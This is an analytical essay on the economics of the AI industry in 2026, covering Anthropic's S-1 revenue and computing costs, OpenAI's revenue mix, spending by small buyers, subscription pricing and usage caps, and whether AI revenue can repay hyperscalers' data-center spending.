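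Kedrosky acknowledges that OpenRouter is only part of the market, but considers its data useful because its customers want to use the best models. Their behavior in 2026 suggests that many care at least as much about saving money. If so, spending on OpenRouter could level off well before spending elsewhere does.

Slok and Kedrosky agree that people are using more tokens, so more token counts won't settle the argument. A good test would offer lower prices to a random group of customers and compare their total AI spending with that of customers who paid the usual price. It would need to include spending at every seller because a discounted model can take revenue from its rivals, as with Luna.

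Ramp could run a rougher version with its existing records. It could compare later spending by firms that relied on Luna or Terra before the July 30 price cuts with spending by similar firms that relied on models whose prices didn't change. If Slok is right, the first group's total AI spending should rise relative to the second's. If it doesn't rise, cheaper tokens are saving buyers money without increasing revenue. The comparison would need to continue well into 2027, because many firms can't increase an AI budget until they set a new one.

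## What do AI companies earn from these buyers, after costs?

Anthropic's customers now pay it more than it spends on computing, but not yet enough to cover all its costs. In the third quarter of 2026 it had revenue of $17.0 billion, spent $9.9 billion on computing for both customers and research, and made an operating loss of $0.6 billion. Customers who spend less than $100,000 a year supplied about a quarter of its revenue over the past year. OpenAI probably gets more than half of its revenue from small buyers, but it has published much less than Anthropic. It has filed confidentially for a public offering (PitchBook, 2026).

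### Anthropic's accounts

An American company that wants to sell shares to the public must first file a registration statement, called an S-1, with the securities regulator. Anthropic published its S-1 on October 26, 2026, and filed *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) a week later. The amendment added results through the end of September. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) notes that these results are unaudited.

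Anthropic's S-1 filing confirms the reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026. That is 14 times the $1.16 billion that Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026) gives for the first half of 2025, slightly more than the 13.6-fold growth in some reports. Revenue for the whole of 2025 was $4.6 billion, up from $386 million the year before and just $41 million in 2023, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026).

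The table combines figures from Tully with those in Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile, and fills the gaps by subtraction.

| Quarter | Revenue | All computing costs | Revenue per dollar of computing | Share of revenue left after computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth of 2025 | $2.0 billion | About $3.0 billion | About $0.70 | None |
| First of 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 | 28% |
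| Second of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 | 52% |
| Third of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 | 42% |

*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's revenue grew 144 percent in the second quarter and 47 percent in the third. Growth also became more expensive. Between the two quarters, revenue rose by $5.4 billion and computing costs by $4.3 billion, or 80 cents for each extra dollar of revenue. Anthropic attributes this mainly to $5.0 billion of capacity that it rented at short notice, at much higher prices than under its multi-year contracts. If that capacity had cost a third less, 52 percent of revenue would have been left after computing costs, as in the second quarter.

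Anthropic also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the nine months to September, which has little to do with serving customers. About $94 billion came from changes in the value of convertible notes, which investors can exchange for shares, and similar instruments. The notes become more valuable as the company does, and accounting rules treat the increase as a loss even though the company pays out no cash. Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash over the same period.

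### Metered use, subscriptions and cloud sales

About four fifths of Anthropic's revenue comes from usage-based charges. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives the split for the first half of the year, and Sacra gives it for the first nine months. The third-quarter figures below are the difference between the two, so the rows don't add up exactly.

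| Period in 2026 | Consumption | Subscriptions | Subscriptions' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | $13.1 billion | $3.2 billion | 20% |
| Third quarter | $13.2 billion | $3.8 billion | 22% |
| Nine months | $26.3 billion | $6.9 billion | 21% |

Anthropic therefore earned more from subscriptions in the third quarter than in the whole first half.

This split describes how customers pay, not which product they use. On Anthropic's self-service plan for enterprises, a firm pays at least $20 a month for each employee's seat, plus API rates for whatever the employees use. An office worker who asks Claude to check a spreadsheet can therefore generate both kinds of revenue without using an API. Consumption revenue also includes large negotiated contracts, so it is much broader than pay-as-you-go.

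Anthropic's revenue and gross margin also depend on how it records sales of Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 for Claude, the cloud company keeps $20, and running the model costs Anthropic $40. If Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the $20 as a selling expense, its gross margin is 60 percent. If it records only the $80 it receives, its gross margin is 50 percent, though it still earns $40. Comparing two developers' revenue or margins can mislead if they record cloud sales differently.

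Price cuts have so far taken little from Anthropic's revenue. Nolan reports that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, and with the same usage, third-quarter revenue would have been $17.6 billion, so they lowered it by only 3 or 4 percent. The average price on OpenRouter fell much more, partly because buyers chose cheaper models. For Anthropic, that would mean either lost sales or customers moving to its own cheaper models.

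### Large customers and retention

More than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic in the year to September 2026, up from 950 a year earlier. They averaged $2.2 million each and supplied 74 percent of revenue, with the rest coming from about 40 million smaller customers. Rijo reports that more than 1,900 customers spent over $1 million and about 250 spent over $10 million.

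The five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months, or roughly $8.3 billion. Assuming they were the same five companies throughout, their share fell from an implied 29 percent or so in the first half to 21 percent in the third quarter.

Net revenue retention compares what a group of customers spends now with what the same customers spent a year ago. Anthropic's was about 900 percent at the end of September, meaning that last year's customers now spend about nine times as much. If that rate applied to all of its $1.4 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2025, those customers would have spent $12.4 billion a year later, nearly three quarters of the total. New customers would account for the rest.

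Net revenue retention is nearly useless for judging small customers. Suppose 100 customers each spent $1,000 last year. Sixty have left, 39 spend the same, and one has built a successful product on Claude and now spends $861,000. Net revenue retention is 900 percent, although most of the customers have gone. Anthropic may well be losing small buyers in a similar way without its figure showing it, because a few thousand large accounts dominate the sum.

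It also doesn't show what customers will spend next year. Kahn points out that many contracts let them cut their use or leave at short notice. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue yet to be earned, which was less than its sales in one quarter. Anthropic also estimated that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue that year, or about $2 billion, came from customers who violated its usage policy or commercial terms. Enforcing those rules would cost it some of that revenue.

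### OpenAI's revenue

In spring 2026, OpenAI said its revenue was $2 billion a month, with more than 40 percent coming from enterprises. Consumers therefore accounted for at most $1.2 billion a month, nearly all of it from subscriptions.

Its business revenue divides less neatly. If the 9 million business users it reported in February paid $25 a month each, they brought in $225 million. Assuming that OpenAI includes API sales in its enterprise share, that leaves at least $575 million a month for the API and other business sales:

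| Source of revenue | Per month, spring 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers | Up to $1.2 billion | Up to 60% |
| Business seats | About $0.2 billion | 11% |
| API and other business sales | About $0.6 billion or more | 29% or more |

Anthropic's consumption revenue averaged about $1.3 billion a month in the first quarter, if it was also four fifths of total revenue then. Anthropic therefore sold perhaps twice as much metered access as OpenAI, though OpenAI had higher total revenue. The seat price is a guess, but using $15 or $35 would change the comparison little.

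OpenAI's revenue is probably much higher by now, because it has about 70 percent more paying subscribers than in February.

### How much comes from small buyers?

In the year to September, Anthropic received about $9.2 billion from 40 million customers who each spent less than $100,000. The average was $230 each, or nearly the price of a $20-a-month subscription for a year. Many of these customers joined during the year, so on average they presumably pay more than $20 in the months when they pay at all.

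Subscriptions supplied about $7.3 billion in the same twelve months, if their share of revenue in late 2025 was also around a fifth. If small customers bought all of those subscriptions, they spent $1.9 billion on metered use. If large companies bought a quarter of them, small customers spent about $3.7 billion on metered use. Small customers' direct pay-as-you-go spending is therefore probably 5 to 10 percent of Anthropic's revenue. This spending is the closest match to what OpenRouter's data cover.

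The $100,000 line separates customers by the size of their bills, which doesn't quite match the size of their firms. A multinational that is still testing Claude may spend $60,000. In Ramp's data, the heaviest 1 percent of AI buyers spent a median of $10,200 per employee in October. At that rate, even a one-person firm would cross the line within a year.

The range below allows for these problems and for small buyers who use a model through another company's product.

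| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, year to September 2026 | $7.3 billion (21%) | $9.2 billion (26%) | $13.6 billion (38%) |
| OpenAI, spring 2026 rate for a full year | $12.0 billion (50%) | $14.4 billion (60%) | $16.8 billion (70%) |
| Both | $19 billion (33%) | $24 billion (40%) | $30 billion (51%) |

For Anthropic, the low estimate assumes that large firms account for a fifth of the spending below $100,000. The high estimate adds half of what the five largest customers spend, assuming they resell it to small buyers. For OpenAI, the low estimate assumes that consumers provide only half of revenue, and the high estimate adds a quarter of enterprise revenue to the consumer share. The totals mix different periods and leave out Google, so they give only a rough sense of scale, but they are enough to show that AI revenue does not come almost entirely from big corporate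 contracts.

### Small buyers at one remove

A coding tool that buys $50 million of tokens looks like one large customer in Anthropic's accounts. But if 400,000 freelancers and small firms pay for the tool, its token purchases depend on whether they renew their subscriptions, so the demand comes from small buyers.

The toolmaker can also switch models without asking its users. Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which sells software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic released a competing legal product. The coding tool Cursor has built one of its models on an open-weight Chinese model, so it needs to buy less from Anthropic. A model developer can therefore lose revenue from small buyers even when those buyers spend as much as before.

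Startups often pay for tokens with investors' money. A startup might earn $1 million a year from its customers and spend $1.5 million on tokens and $2.5 million on salaries, with investors covering the $3 million gap. If the investors stop, the startup can't keep buying as many tokens, even if its customers like the product.

Most of the biggest spenders in Ramp's data have venture funding, so some of their spending may depend on new investment. As an illustration, if a fifth of the revenue from Anthropic's large customers did, a funding slump would put about $5 billion a year, or 15 percent of the company's revenue, at risk. Startups have always bought computers and software before making a profit, and some of them will eventually pay their bills from sales. But their purchases are weaker evidence of lasting demand than a $20 subscription that a plumber pays for out of earnings.

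### The $110 billion estimate

The research newsletter Exponential View puts spending on generative AI outside China at about $110 billion in the year to June 2026. Anthropic's revenue in that period was $19.7 billion, or 18 percent of the total. OpenAI's was probably close to $20 billion, judging by the monthly rates it gave for the end of 2025 and spring 2026. Google, Microsoft, smaller developers, companies that host open-weight models, and application makers would have to account for most of the remaining $70 billion.

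That is plausible, but such a total depends heavily on how the analyst treats resale. Anthropic's five largest customers spent about $4.7 billion with it in the first half of 2026. If they all resold Claude inside their own products, adding their sales to Anthropic's revenue would count that $4.7 billion twice.

Spending on AI features in existing software is even harder to measure. When a company adds an AI assistant to an office suite and raises the price, counting the whole subscription as AI spending would inflate the total, but counting none of it would miss real demand. Leaving out China also omits the home market of several developers that lead OpenRouter's token rankings.

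The $110 billion is far below the $280 billion for 2026 that Barrero and colleagues derived from executives' answers, but their figure covers a later period and includes much more than payments to AI sellers.

### Why flat subscriptions depend on light users

A flat subscription works like a gym membership. People who rarely come pay for those who come every day. The example below has 100 subscribers on a $20 plan, with invented costs:

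| Type of user | Subscribers | Monthly cost to serve each | Gain or loss on each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 60 | $3 | $17 gain | $1,020 gain |
| Moderate | 30 | $15 | $5 gain | $150 gain |
| Heavy | 10 | $120 | $100 loss | $1,000 loss |
| All | 100 | $18.30 on average | $1.70 gain | $170 gain |

The seller makes $170 on $2,000 of revenue, and its profit would fall to zero if ten light users cancelled. This is a risk when the free version is good, because light users have the least reason to keep paying.

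Agents can make heavy users even more expensive to serve, because they can run all night. If the heavy users' costs doubled to $240 each, the seller would lose $1,030 a month. If a usage limit held their costs to $60 each, the seller would gain $770 a month. If the limit also drove away half of the heavy users, the gain would rise to $970, because the seller would still have been losing money on each of them. This is one reason a subscriber count is a poor guide to profits.

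Critics often overstate what AI companies lose on heavy users, because they value tokens at API prices, which include a margin, and count everything above the subscription fee as a loss. Anthropic's total computing costs in the third quarter were 58 cents per dollar of revenue. At that ratio, a $20 subscriber becomes unprofitable only after using about $34 worth of tokens at list prices. The true threshold may be higher, since the 58 cents includes computing for research, which doesn't increase when one more subscriber runs an agent. But the agent job priced at $1.89 in the earlier billing example would reach $34 after 18 runs, and a busy programmer could do that in a few days.

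### Usage caps and metered billing

In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was losing money on its $200 ChatGPT plan because people used it much more than expected.

Coding tools were the first to change their terms. In June 2025 Cursor replaced the fixed number of requests on its $20 plan with $20 of model use at API prices. Some customers used up the allowance in days and received unexpected bills, and the company apologized and offered refunds. That same month GitHub, the code-hosting company owned by Microsoft, began limiting how often subscribers to its Copilot assistant could use the more expensive models, and charged 4 cents for each extra request.

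Anthropic followed in August 2025 with weekly limits on Claude subscriptions, on top of limits that reset every five hours. It said the change would affect fewer than 5 percent of subscribers. Some had been running its coding agent around the clock, and one had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of tokens on a $200 plan. In April 2026 it stopped letting subscribers use their allowances in outside agents such as OpenClaw, which had to switch to metered payment.

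By late 2026, plans typically combined a monthly fee with metered charges. Sacra describes Claude plans with an included allowance, larger allowances on more expensive plans, and metered charges beyond the limit. This shifts the cost of heavy use back to heavy users, while everyone else still pays a predictable monthly fee.

Demand kept growing after the limits arrived. Anthropic's subscription revenue of $3.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 was more than twice its average for the two preceding quarters. The limits may still have driven some people away, and a company total doesn't show how fast revenue would have grown without them. But if most subscribers had wanted Claude only for unlimited computing at a fixed price, revenue should have stalled.

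Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* notes that some organizations have pulled back because of consumption costs. A firm with a flat plan has no reason to ask whether a task is worth its tokens. Under metered pricing, the firm pays for each task and drops those that aren't worth the price, so the seller loses usage that had never covered its cost.

### What free users cost and what advertising brings in

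Around 1.1 billion of ChatGPT's weekly users don't pay. The cost of serving them depends enormously on which model answers. In June 2025 the average user sent about four messages a day, or 120 a month. Assume that each message involves 1,000 input tokens and 400 output tokens, priced at OpenAI's own list prices for summer 2026:

| Model | Cost per message | Per free user per month | 1.1 billion users for a year |
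|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna (small) | 0.07 cents | 8 cents | $1.1 billion |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (large) | 1.7 cents | $2.04 | $27 billion |

OpenAI's actual cost per token is presumably below its list prices, but long conversations, reasoning, images and the removal of chat limits in August would all push the total up. Even so, the comparison shows how a company can afford free chat for a billion people as long as it sends most of their questions to a small model, and why Google restricted free Gemini accounts to its lightest model.

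Advertising covers only a little of the cost of serving free users so far. OpenAI began testing ads in early 2026 on the free version of ChatGPT and the $8 plan, while Anthropic promised in a Super Bowl campaign to keep Claude free of them. By late March, OpenAI's test was bringing in about $8 million a month, or more than $100 million a year, which was less than half a percent of the company's revenue. Serving free users at Luna's prices would cost about eleven times what the ads brought in.

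The test had been running for only six weeks and reached a limited group of users, so it is a poor guide to what ads could earn. The amount needed is small by the standards of online advertising. A dollar a year from each free user would cover the cost in the first row of the table but fall far short of the cost in the second.

A company's gross margin can depend heavily on whether it counts the cost of serving free users as a cost of revenue or as marketing. Suppose a seller has revenue of $100, spends $35 serving paying customers and spends $20 serving free ones. If it includes both in the cost of revenue, its gross margin is 45 percent. If it counts the $20 as marketing, its gross margin is 65 percent.

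OpenAI's reported margins show a gap of this kind. The news site The Information reported that OpenAI's "compute margin," which counts only the cost of running models for paying users, was about 70 percent in October 2025, and that its gross margin for all of 2025 was 33 percent. The cost of serving free users probably explains much of the difference, although the two figures also cover different periods and other different costs.

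### Are AI prices subsidized?

In the second and third quarters of 2026, Anthropic's customers paid more than the full cost of its computing, including computing for research. The average customer must therefore have paid more than the computing cost of serving them. Many critics argue that investors are paying part of every customer's AI bill, so demand will collapse when prices rise to cover costs. Investors were covering part of the bill for Anthropic as a whole in late 2025, when the company collected about 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing.

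Anthropic's gross margin is less certain. Before the public filing, PitchBook estimated about 44 percent for the second quarter. This looks too low unless other costs of serving customers were large, since 52 percent of revenue was left that quarter even after research computing. Kahn reports a cost of revenue of $2.4 billion for the first half, which would give a gross margin of 85 percent. He also reports $9.7 billion for research computing, bringing the total to $12.1 billion, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives only $8.9 billion for all computing. The $9.7 billion may include researchers' salaries, but the discrepancy makes the 85 percent figure unreliable.

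Subtracting all computing from revenue avoids the problem of dividing it between customers and research. The table continues down to the operating loss for the third quarter:

| Third quarter of 2026 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 17.0 |
| All computing | −9.9 |
| Left after computing | 7.1 |
| Charges for matching employees' donations | −2.0 |
| Salaries, sales and all other operating costs | −5.7 |
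| Operating loss | −0.6 |

Without the donation charges, which used no cash, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8 percent of revenue. Its preferred "adjusted" margin, which also excludes pay in shares, was 15 percent. Employees would presumably want cash if they didn't get shares, so the 8 percent is closer to what the business earned.

Gross margin excludes research spending, which AI developers can't treat as optional. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's current revenue comes from models no more than six months old, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026). Any estimate of what it costs to keep current revenue should therefore include most of the cost of the next model.

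Subsidies also vary between customers. The heavy user in the subscription example gets $120 of computing for $20, and light users on the same plan cover the difference, while an API customer pays for every token. Application makers may also sell at a loss. If a startup pays Anthropic $12 for tokens and sells the result for $10, Anthropic earns its normal margin and the startup's investors cover the loss. A model developer can therefore be profitable even when an application's customers pay subsidized prices.

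The same can happen among suppliers. Anthropic pays less for computing under multi-year contracts than at short notice, and its accounts can't show whether the companies selling it that computing will recover what they spent on buildings and chips.

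## How much capital spending can this revenue support?

Exponential View estimates that AI revenue was $110 billion in the twelve months to June 2026. Revenue at that rate can pay for about $250 billion to $300 billion of data centers. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend more than twice that on capital in 2026 alone, though not all of it on AI. Revenue would have to reach roughly $320 billion a year to repay what these four companies have spent on AI since the start of 2024. It will reach that level in early 2028 if it doubles every year, but not if customers use more tokens without spending more money.

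### Spending in 2026 and plans for 2027

The four companies spent just over $210 billion on capital in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their combined guidance for the full year at $720 billion to $740 billion. Fitzgerald's total in January was about $640 billion, and other counts early in the year were close to $700 billion.

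| | Third quarter of 2026 | Guidance for 2026 | Known split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | About $220 billion | 65% for its cloud business, AWS |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion | About 65% of technical infrastructure is servers and networking |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | About $170 billion | About three quarters is short-lived equipment |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion | |

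Amazon spent $128 billion in 2025, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion in October, but only because outside suppliers were late delivering computing capacity. It expects to spend more than $50 billion in the last quarter of the year, according to *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026).

Guidance for 2027 does not yet include dollar figures. Alphabet expects its spending to "increase significantly", and Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more". Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a trillion dollars between them.

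These totals leave out some large builders. Dubach includes Oracle and gets $560 billion for the first three quarters, compared with about $515 billion for the other four companies. Capital expenditure also leaves out some projects because the company rents the building. Meta is funding a fifth of the $41 billion cost of data centers in Louisiana and Texas, and will pay rent on them starting in 2028 and 2029.

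### How much of it is for AI?

None of the four companies' headline figures separates AI from other spending. Amazon's includes warehouse robots and satellites. If AWS gets 65 percent of Amazon's spending for the whole year, as it did in the third quarter, the four companies will spend about $650 billion on computing infrastructure. Some of that infrastructure will run ordinary websites, databases, search and video. If somewhat more than three quarters of the money goes to AI, AI spending will be about $500 billion, the figure used below. The true number could easily be $100 billion higher or lower.

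About two thirds of this money probably goes on chips, servers and networking, and the rest on buildings and power equipment. Alphabet's and Microsoft's figures both suggest a similar split. S&P Global (2026) reports that Alphabet planned to spend about 60 percent on servers over the full year, but that figure excludes networking, which is counted with the data centers.

The split matters because a building can outlast several generations of chips. In its accounts, Alphabet spreads the cost of servers and networking over six years and the cost of data centers over seven to 40 years.

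### The revenue that a data center needs

Think of a data center as a loan that its customers repay in equal yearly installments. Let K be the capital, r the return that investors require and n the number of years the equipment earns money. The installment A must be large enough for all the payments, discounted to today, to equal K:

K = A/(1 + r) + A/(1 + r)² + … + A/(1 + r)ⁿ = A × [1 − (1 + r)^−n] / r

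Solving for A gives the yearly cost of the capital. But customers also have to cover electricity, salaries and other running costs. If m is the share of revenue left after those costs, the revenue needed each year is:

R = K × [r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)] / m

For $100 of chips that last five years, with a required return of 10 percent, the annual installment is $26.38. In the first year, $10 of that is the investors' return and $16.38 repays part of the original $100. If 60 percent of revenue is left after running costs, customers must pay $26.38 ÷ 0.6, or about $44 a year.

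| Assumptions | Revenue needed each year per $100 of capital | Capital that $110 billion a year supports |
|---|---|---|
| Base case: 5 years, 10% return, m = 0.6 | $44 | $250 billion |
| Chips last 3 years | $67 | $164 billion |
| Chips last 6 years | $38 | $287 billion |
| Required return of 5% | $38 | $286 billion |
| Required return of 15% | $50 | $221 billion |
| m = 0.4 | $66 | $167 billion |
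| m = 0.8 | $33 | $334 billion |
| Buildings and power only, 20 years | $20 | $562 billion |
| Two thirds chips (5 years), one third buildings (20 years) | $36 | $307 billion |

The required return matters less than the life of the chips or the running costs. The last row is closest to what the four companies are buying. It assumes the owner can put new chips in the same building when the old ones wear out.

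Delay also raises the revenue needed in later years. If $100 of chips earn nothing in their first year, because the power connection is late or customers are slow to arrive, they need to bring in about $58 in each of the remaining four years.

### Why a developer's gross margin is the wrong number

Using an AI developer's gross margin for m would count the cost of the chips twice. Both are shares of revenue left after costs, but the developer's gross margin is what remains after it has paid rent for computers, and most of that rent pays for the chips.

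Suppose customers pay a developer $100. The developer pays a cloud company $50 to run the model and spends $30 on salaries and sales. The cloud company spends $10 of its $50 on electricity and staff. The developer's gross margin is 50 percent, but the two companies' running costs other than capital total only $40, so m is 0.6. The remaining $60 is made up of $40 at the cloud company and $20 of profit at the developer.

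If the developer keeps its $20, only $40 of the original $100 is left to pay for the data center. The m = 0.4 row then applies, and the revenue needed rises to $66 per $100 of chips. The base case is therefore favorable to the builders, because all the profit in the chain goes toward repaying the capital.

Anthropic's accounts provide a rough check on the 0.6. In the third quarter of 2026, its costs, excluding computing and donation charges, were $5.7 billion on revenue of $17.0 billion. If a fifth of its $9.9 billion computing bill paid for electricity and data center staff, 55 percent of revenue was left for capital and profit. Using the 42 percent of revenue left after the whole computing bill instead would raise the revenue needed per $100 of five-year chips from $48 to $63.

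### The size of the gap

At the blended rate of $36 of annual revenue per $100 of capital spending, the $500 billion for 2026 requires about $180 billion of revenue a year. Revenue also has to pay for earlier data centers. Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four companies spent about $250 billion in 2024, and they spent roughly $410 billion in 2025. If half of the 2024 spending and 65 percent of the 2025 spending was for AI, AI spending over the three years comes to about $900 billion, which requires about $320 billion of revenue a year.

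Revenue is now well above $110 billion a year. That total includes $19.7 billion from Anthropic, whose third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year. Using the newer figure raises the total to nearly $160 billion, even if no other seller has grown. That would be about half the revenue needed to support the four companies' spending.

Revenue from small buyers can currently support only a small part of this capital spending. Anthropic and OpenAI together receive perhaps $24 billion a year from them, which would pay for about $67 billion of chips and buildings. The four companies spend that much on capital in about a month. Small customers spend between $1.9 billion and $3.7 billion a year on pay-as-you-go purchases directly from Anthropic, which would pay for $5 billion to $10 billion of chips and buildings.

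Small buyers account for about 40 percent of the two developers' revenue. To provide the same share of $320 billion, they would have to spend $128 billion a year. At $20 a month, that is 533 million subscriptions, more than five times the number of people who pay for ChatGPT. The same total could come from 100 million customers spending an average of $107 a month. That average is easier to imagine if agents do a good part of people's work, but few of today's subscribers pay close to it. App stores also take a commission on many subscriptions, which lowers m for this kind of revenue.

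### How fast would revenue have to grow?

The table starts from revenue of $110 billion in the year to June 2026 and shows when a full year's revenue would first cover the yearly cost of the capital. The second target adds $700 billion of AI spending in 2027, which assumes that the four companies spend a trillion dollars and that 70 percent of it is for AI.

| Yearly growth in revenue | Year ending when revenue reaches $320 billion (spending to end of 2026) | Year ending when revenue reaches $570 billion (spending to end of 2027) |
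|---|---|---|
| Tripling | Mid-2027 | End of 2027 |
| Doubling | Early 2028 | Late 2028 |
| 50% | Early 2029 | Mid-2030 |
| 25% | Spring 2031 | Late 2033 |
| None | Never | Never |

At 25 percent growth, many of the chips bought in 2026 would wear out before revenue reached the target, so their owners would not earn 10 percent on them. Even at 50 percent growth, revenue would be below the target for two or three years and would later have to exceed $320 billion to make up the shortfall.

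Recent growth has been much faster than this. The rise from $110 billion to nearly $160 billion is about 80 percent a year, measured between the midpoints of the two periods, and it counts growth at only one company. Doubling is therefore a reasonable description of growth in 2026. But Anthropic's growth slowed sharply in the third quarter, and an industry with hundreds of billions of dollars in sales is unlikely to keep doubling for long.

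In the last row, use grows but spending does not. Customers use ten times as many tokens and the average price falls by 90 percent, so revenue stays at $110 billion. An elasticity of about one would produce this result if nothing else changed. If each token also takes a tenth as much computing, the existing chips can handle all the new work, and the chips on order would add no revenue. If computing per token falls by less than 90 percent, sellers need more chips to bring in the same revenue.

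Amazon's Bedrock service, which sells access to many developers' models, falls between these extremes. Its token volume grew almost 17-fold in a year, while spending on it by Fortune 500 companies grew almost sevenfold, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026). The spending figure covers only some of Bedrock's customers, so the comparison is inexact, but it suggests that revenue can grow very fast while the price per token falls by more than half.

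Dubach argues that closing the gap will require money that firms now spend on labor, and that sellers are trying to win that money by charging for results. Suppose a firm pays $4 in wages to resolve a customer complaint. An AI company offers to do it for $1 and uses 20 cents' worth of tokens. If the token cost falls to 2 cents, the AI company can keep charging $1, at least until a competitor offers 50 cents. Such pricing would let revenue grow with the work done. It could also mean that cheaper tokens lower the price of AI less than they usually do, but it is too early to know how many buyers will accept it.

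### Two earlier forecasts

David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia made the best-known estimate of the gap between AI spending and revenue in *AI's $600B Question* (2024). Cahn started with a forecast that Nvidia would soon be selling data center chips at a rate of $150 billion a year. Cahn doubled that to cover buildings, energy and other costs, then doubled it again to give the companies using the chips a gross margin of 50 percent. The result was that AI would need to bring in $600 billion a year to justify the spending. Cahn thought even generous guesses about AI revenue left a shortfall of $500 billion. OpenAI, then the largest seller, had revenue of about $3.4 billion a year.

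Cahn was right about the investment, since Nvidia's data center sales reached a rate of about $142 billion a year by January 2025. The $600 billion is harder to compare with outcomes because it is the revenue that one year's purchases must generate over their lifetime. Many readers compared it with a single year's revenue, which makes the gap look several times too large.

The formula above gives a fairer test. If all of the $300 billion for chips, buildings and other costs had been capital with a five-year life, it would have needed $132 billion of revenue a year. Actual revenue in the year to June 2026 was $110 billion, so customers came close to supporting the 2024 investment within two years, which few people expected at the time. The gap remains mainly because the companies have since spent so much more.

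The consulting firm Bain's *Technology Report 2025* estimated that meeting demand for AI would take about $500 billion a year of investment in data centers, and $2 trillion of annual revenue by 2030 to pay for it. Even after counting the money that firms could save by using AI, Bain expected the total to be $800 billion short of the $2 trillion.

The investment Bain forecast has arrived about four years early. Its revenue forecast can't be judged until 2030, but revenue would have to grow about 90 percent a year to get from $110 billion to $2 trillion by then. Bain also counted savings from moving firms' own computers to the cloud, so it did not expect all of the money to come from AI products. Its $2 trillion is higher than the formula here would give because Bain used the usual ratio of investment to sales at cloud companies, which is $4 of revenue for each dollar invested that year. Those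 companies' revenue has to cover many other costs and earlier investments besides the newest data centers.

### How long do the chips last?

Many doubters think AI chips will lose their value much sooner than companies assume in their accounts. The investor Michael Burry argued in November 2025 that new generations make older chips obsolete in two to three years, and that spreading a chip's cost over five or six years inflates profits.

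Depreciating servers and networking equipment over fewer years could reduce profits substantially. Alphabet spent about $33 billion on this equipment in the third quarter. That adds $5.6 billion a year to its costs if depreciated over six years, and would add $11.1 billion a year over three. After eight quarters of purchases on this scale, three-year depreciation would add about $11 billion more to costs each quarter than six-year depreciation, equal to more than 25% of Alphabet's current operating income.

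Rents are better evidence than accounting rules because they show what customers will still pay to use an old chip. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, the hourly rent for an Nvidia H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. The H100 came out in 2022, so by Burry's reasoning its rent should have been falling steeply.

At $2.35 an hour, an H100 that is busy 80 percent of the time earns about $16,500 a year. An owner who paid $40,000 for the chip and its share of the server and network needs about $10,600 a year to recover the money over five years with a 10 percent return. That leaves almost $6,000 a year for electricity, space and staff, which should be enough.

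But the rent reflects a shortage, and the four companies are spending several hundred billion dollars to end it. If rents fell back to $1.70, the same chip would earn $11,900, barely enough to cover the cost of its capital. A shortage of electricity could also shorten a chip's useful life, because the owner of a data center that can't get more power may replace working chips with new ones that do more work per watt.

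Rapid turnover of model versions doesn't necessarily make chips obsolete. A version of Claude may lose most of its share in a year, but its successor can often run on the same chips. The developer that paid to train the old version loses money, while the owner of the chips still collects rent.

### Sold-out capacity

Supporters of the spending point out that customers want more computing than the cloud companies can supply. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, says the company installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers are "gobbling it up". Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October that demand still exceeded supply and that prices for tokens from high-quality models were better than expected (格隆汇, *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩*, 2026). Alphabet has been so short of capacity that it rents some from other companies, which costs more than using its own.

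Data centers can be full without the work paying for the chips, especially if a cloud company uses the chips for its own free products or rents them to a developer that is spending investors' money.

Cloud profits partly answer this objection. Google Cloud's third-quarter operating income was $11.1 billion, or 36 percent of revenue, up from $3.6 billion, or 24 percent, a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). AWS made $17.8 billion on revenue of $46.0 billion, a margin of 39 percent, according to Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin* (2026). Both profit figures are net of depreciation on existing equipment.

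Depreciation charges don't yet include most of the equipment that the companies have just bought. Alphabet's capital spending in the quarter was six times its $8.4 billion depreciation charge (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Depreciation will therefore rise for years even if spending stops growing, and cloud revenue has to rise with it.

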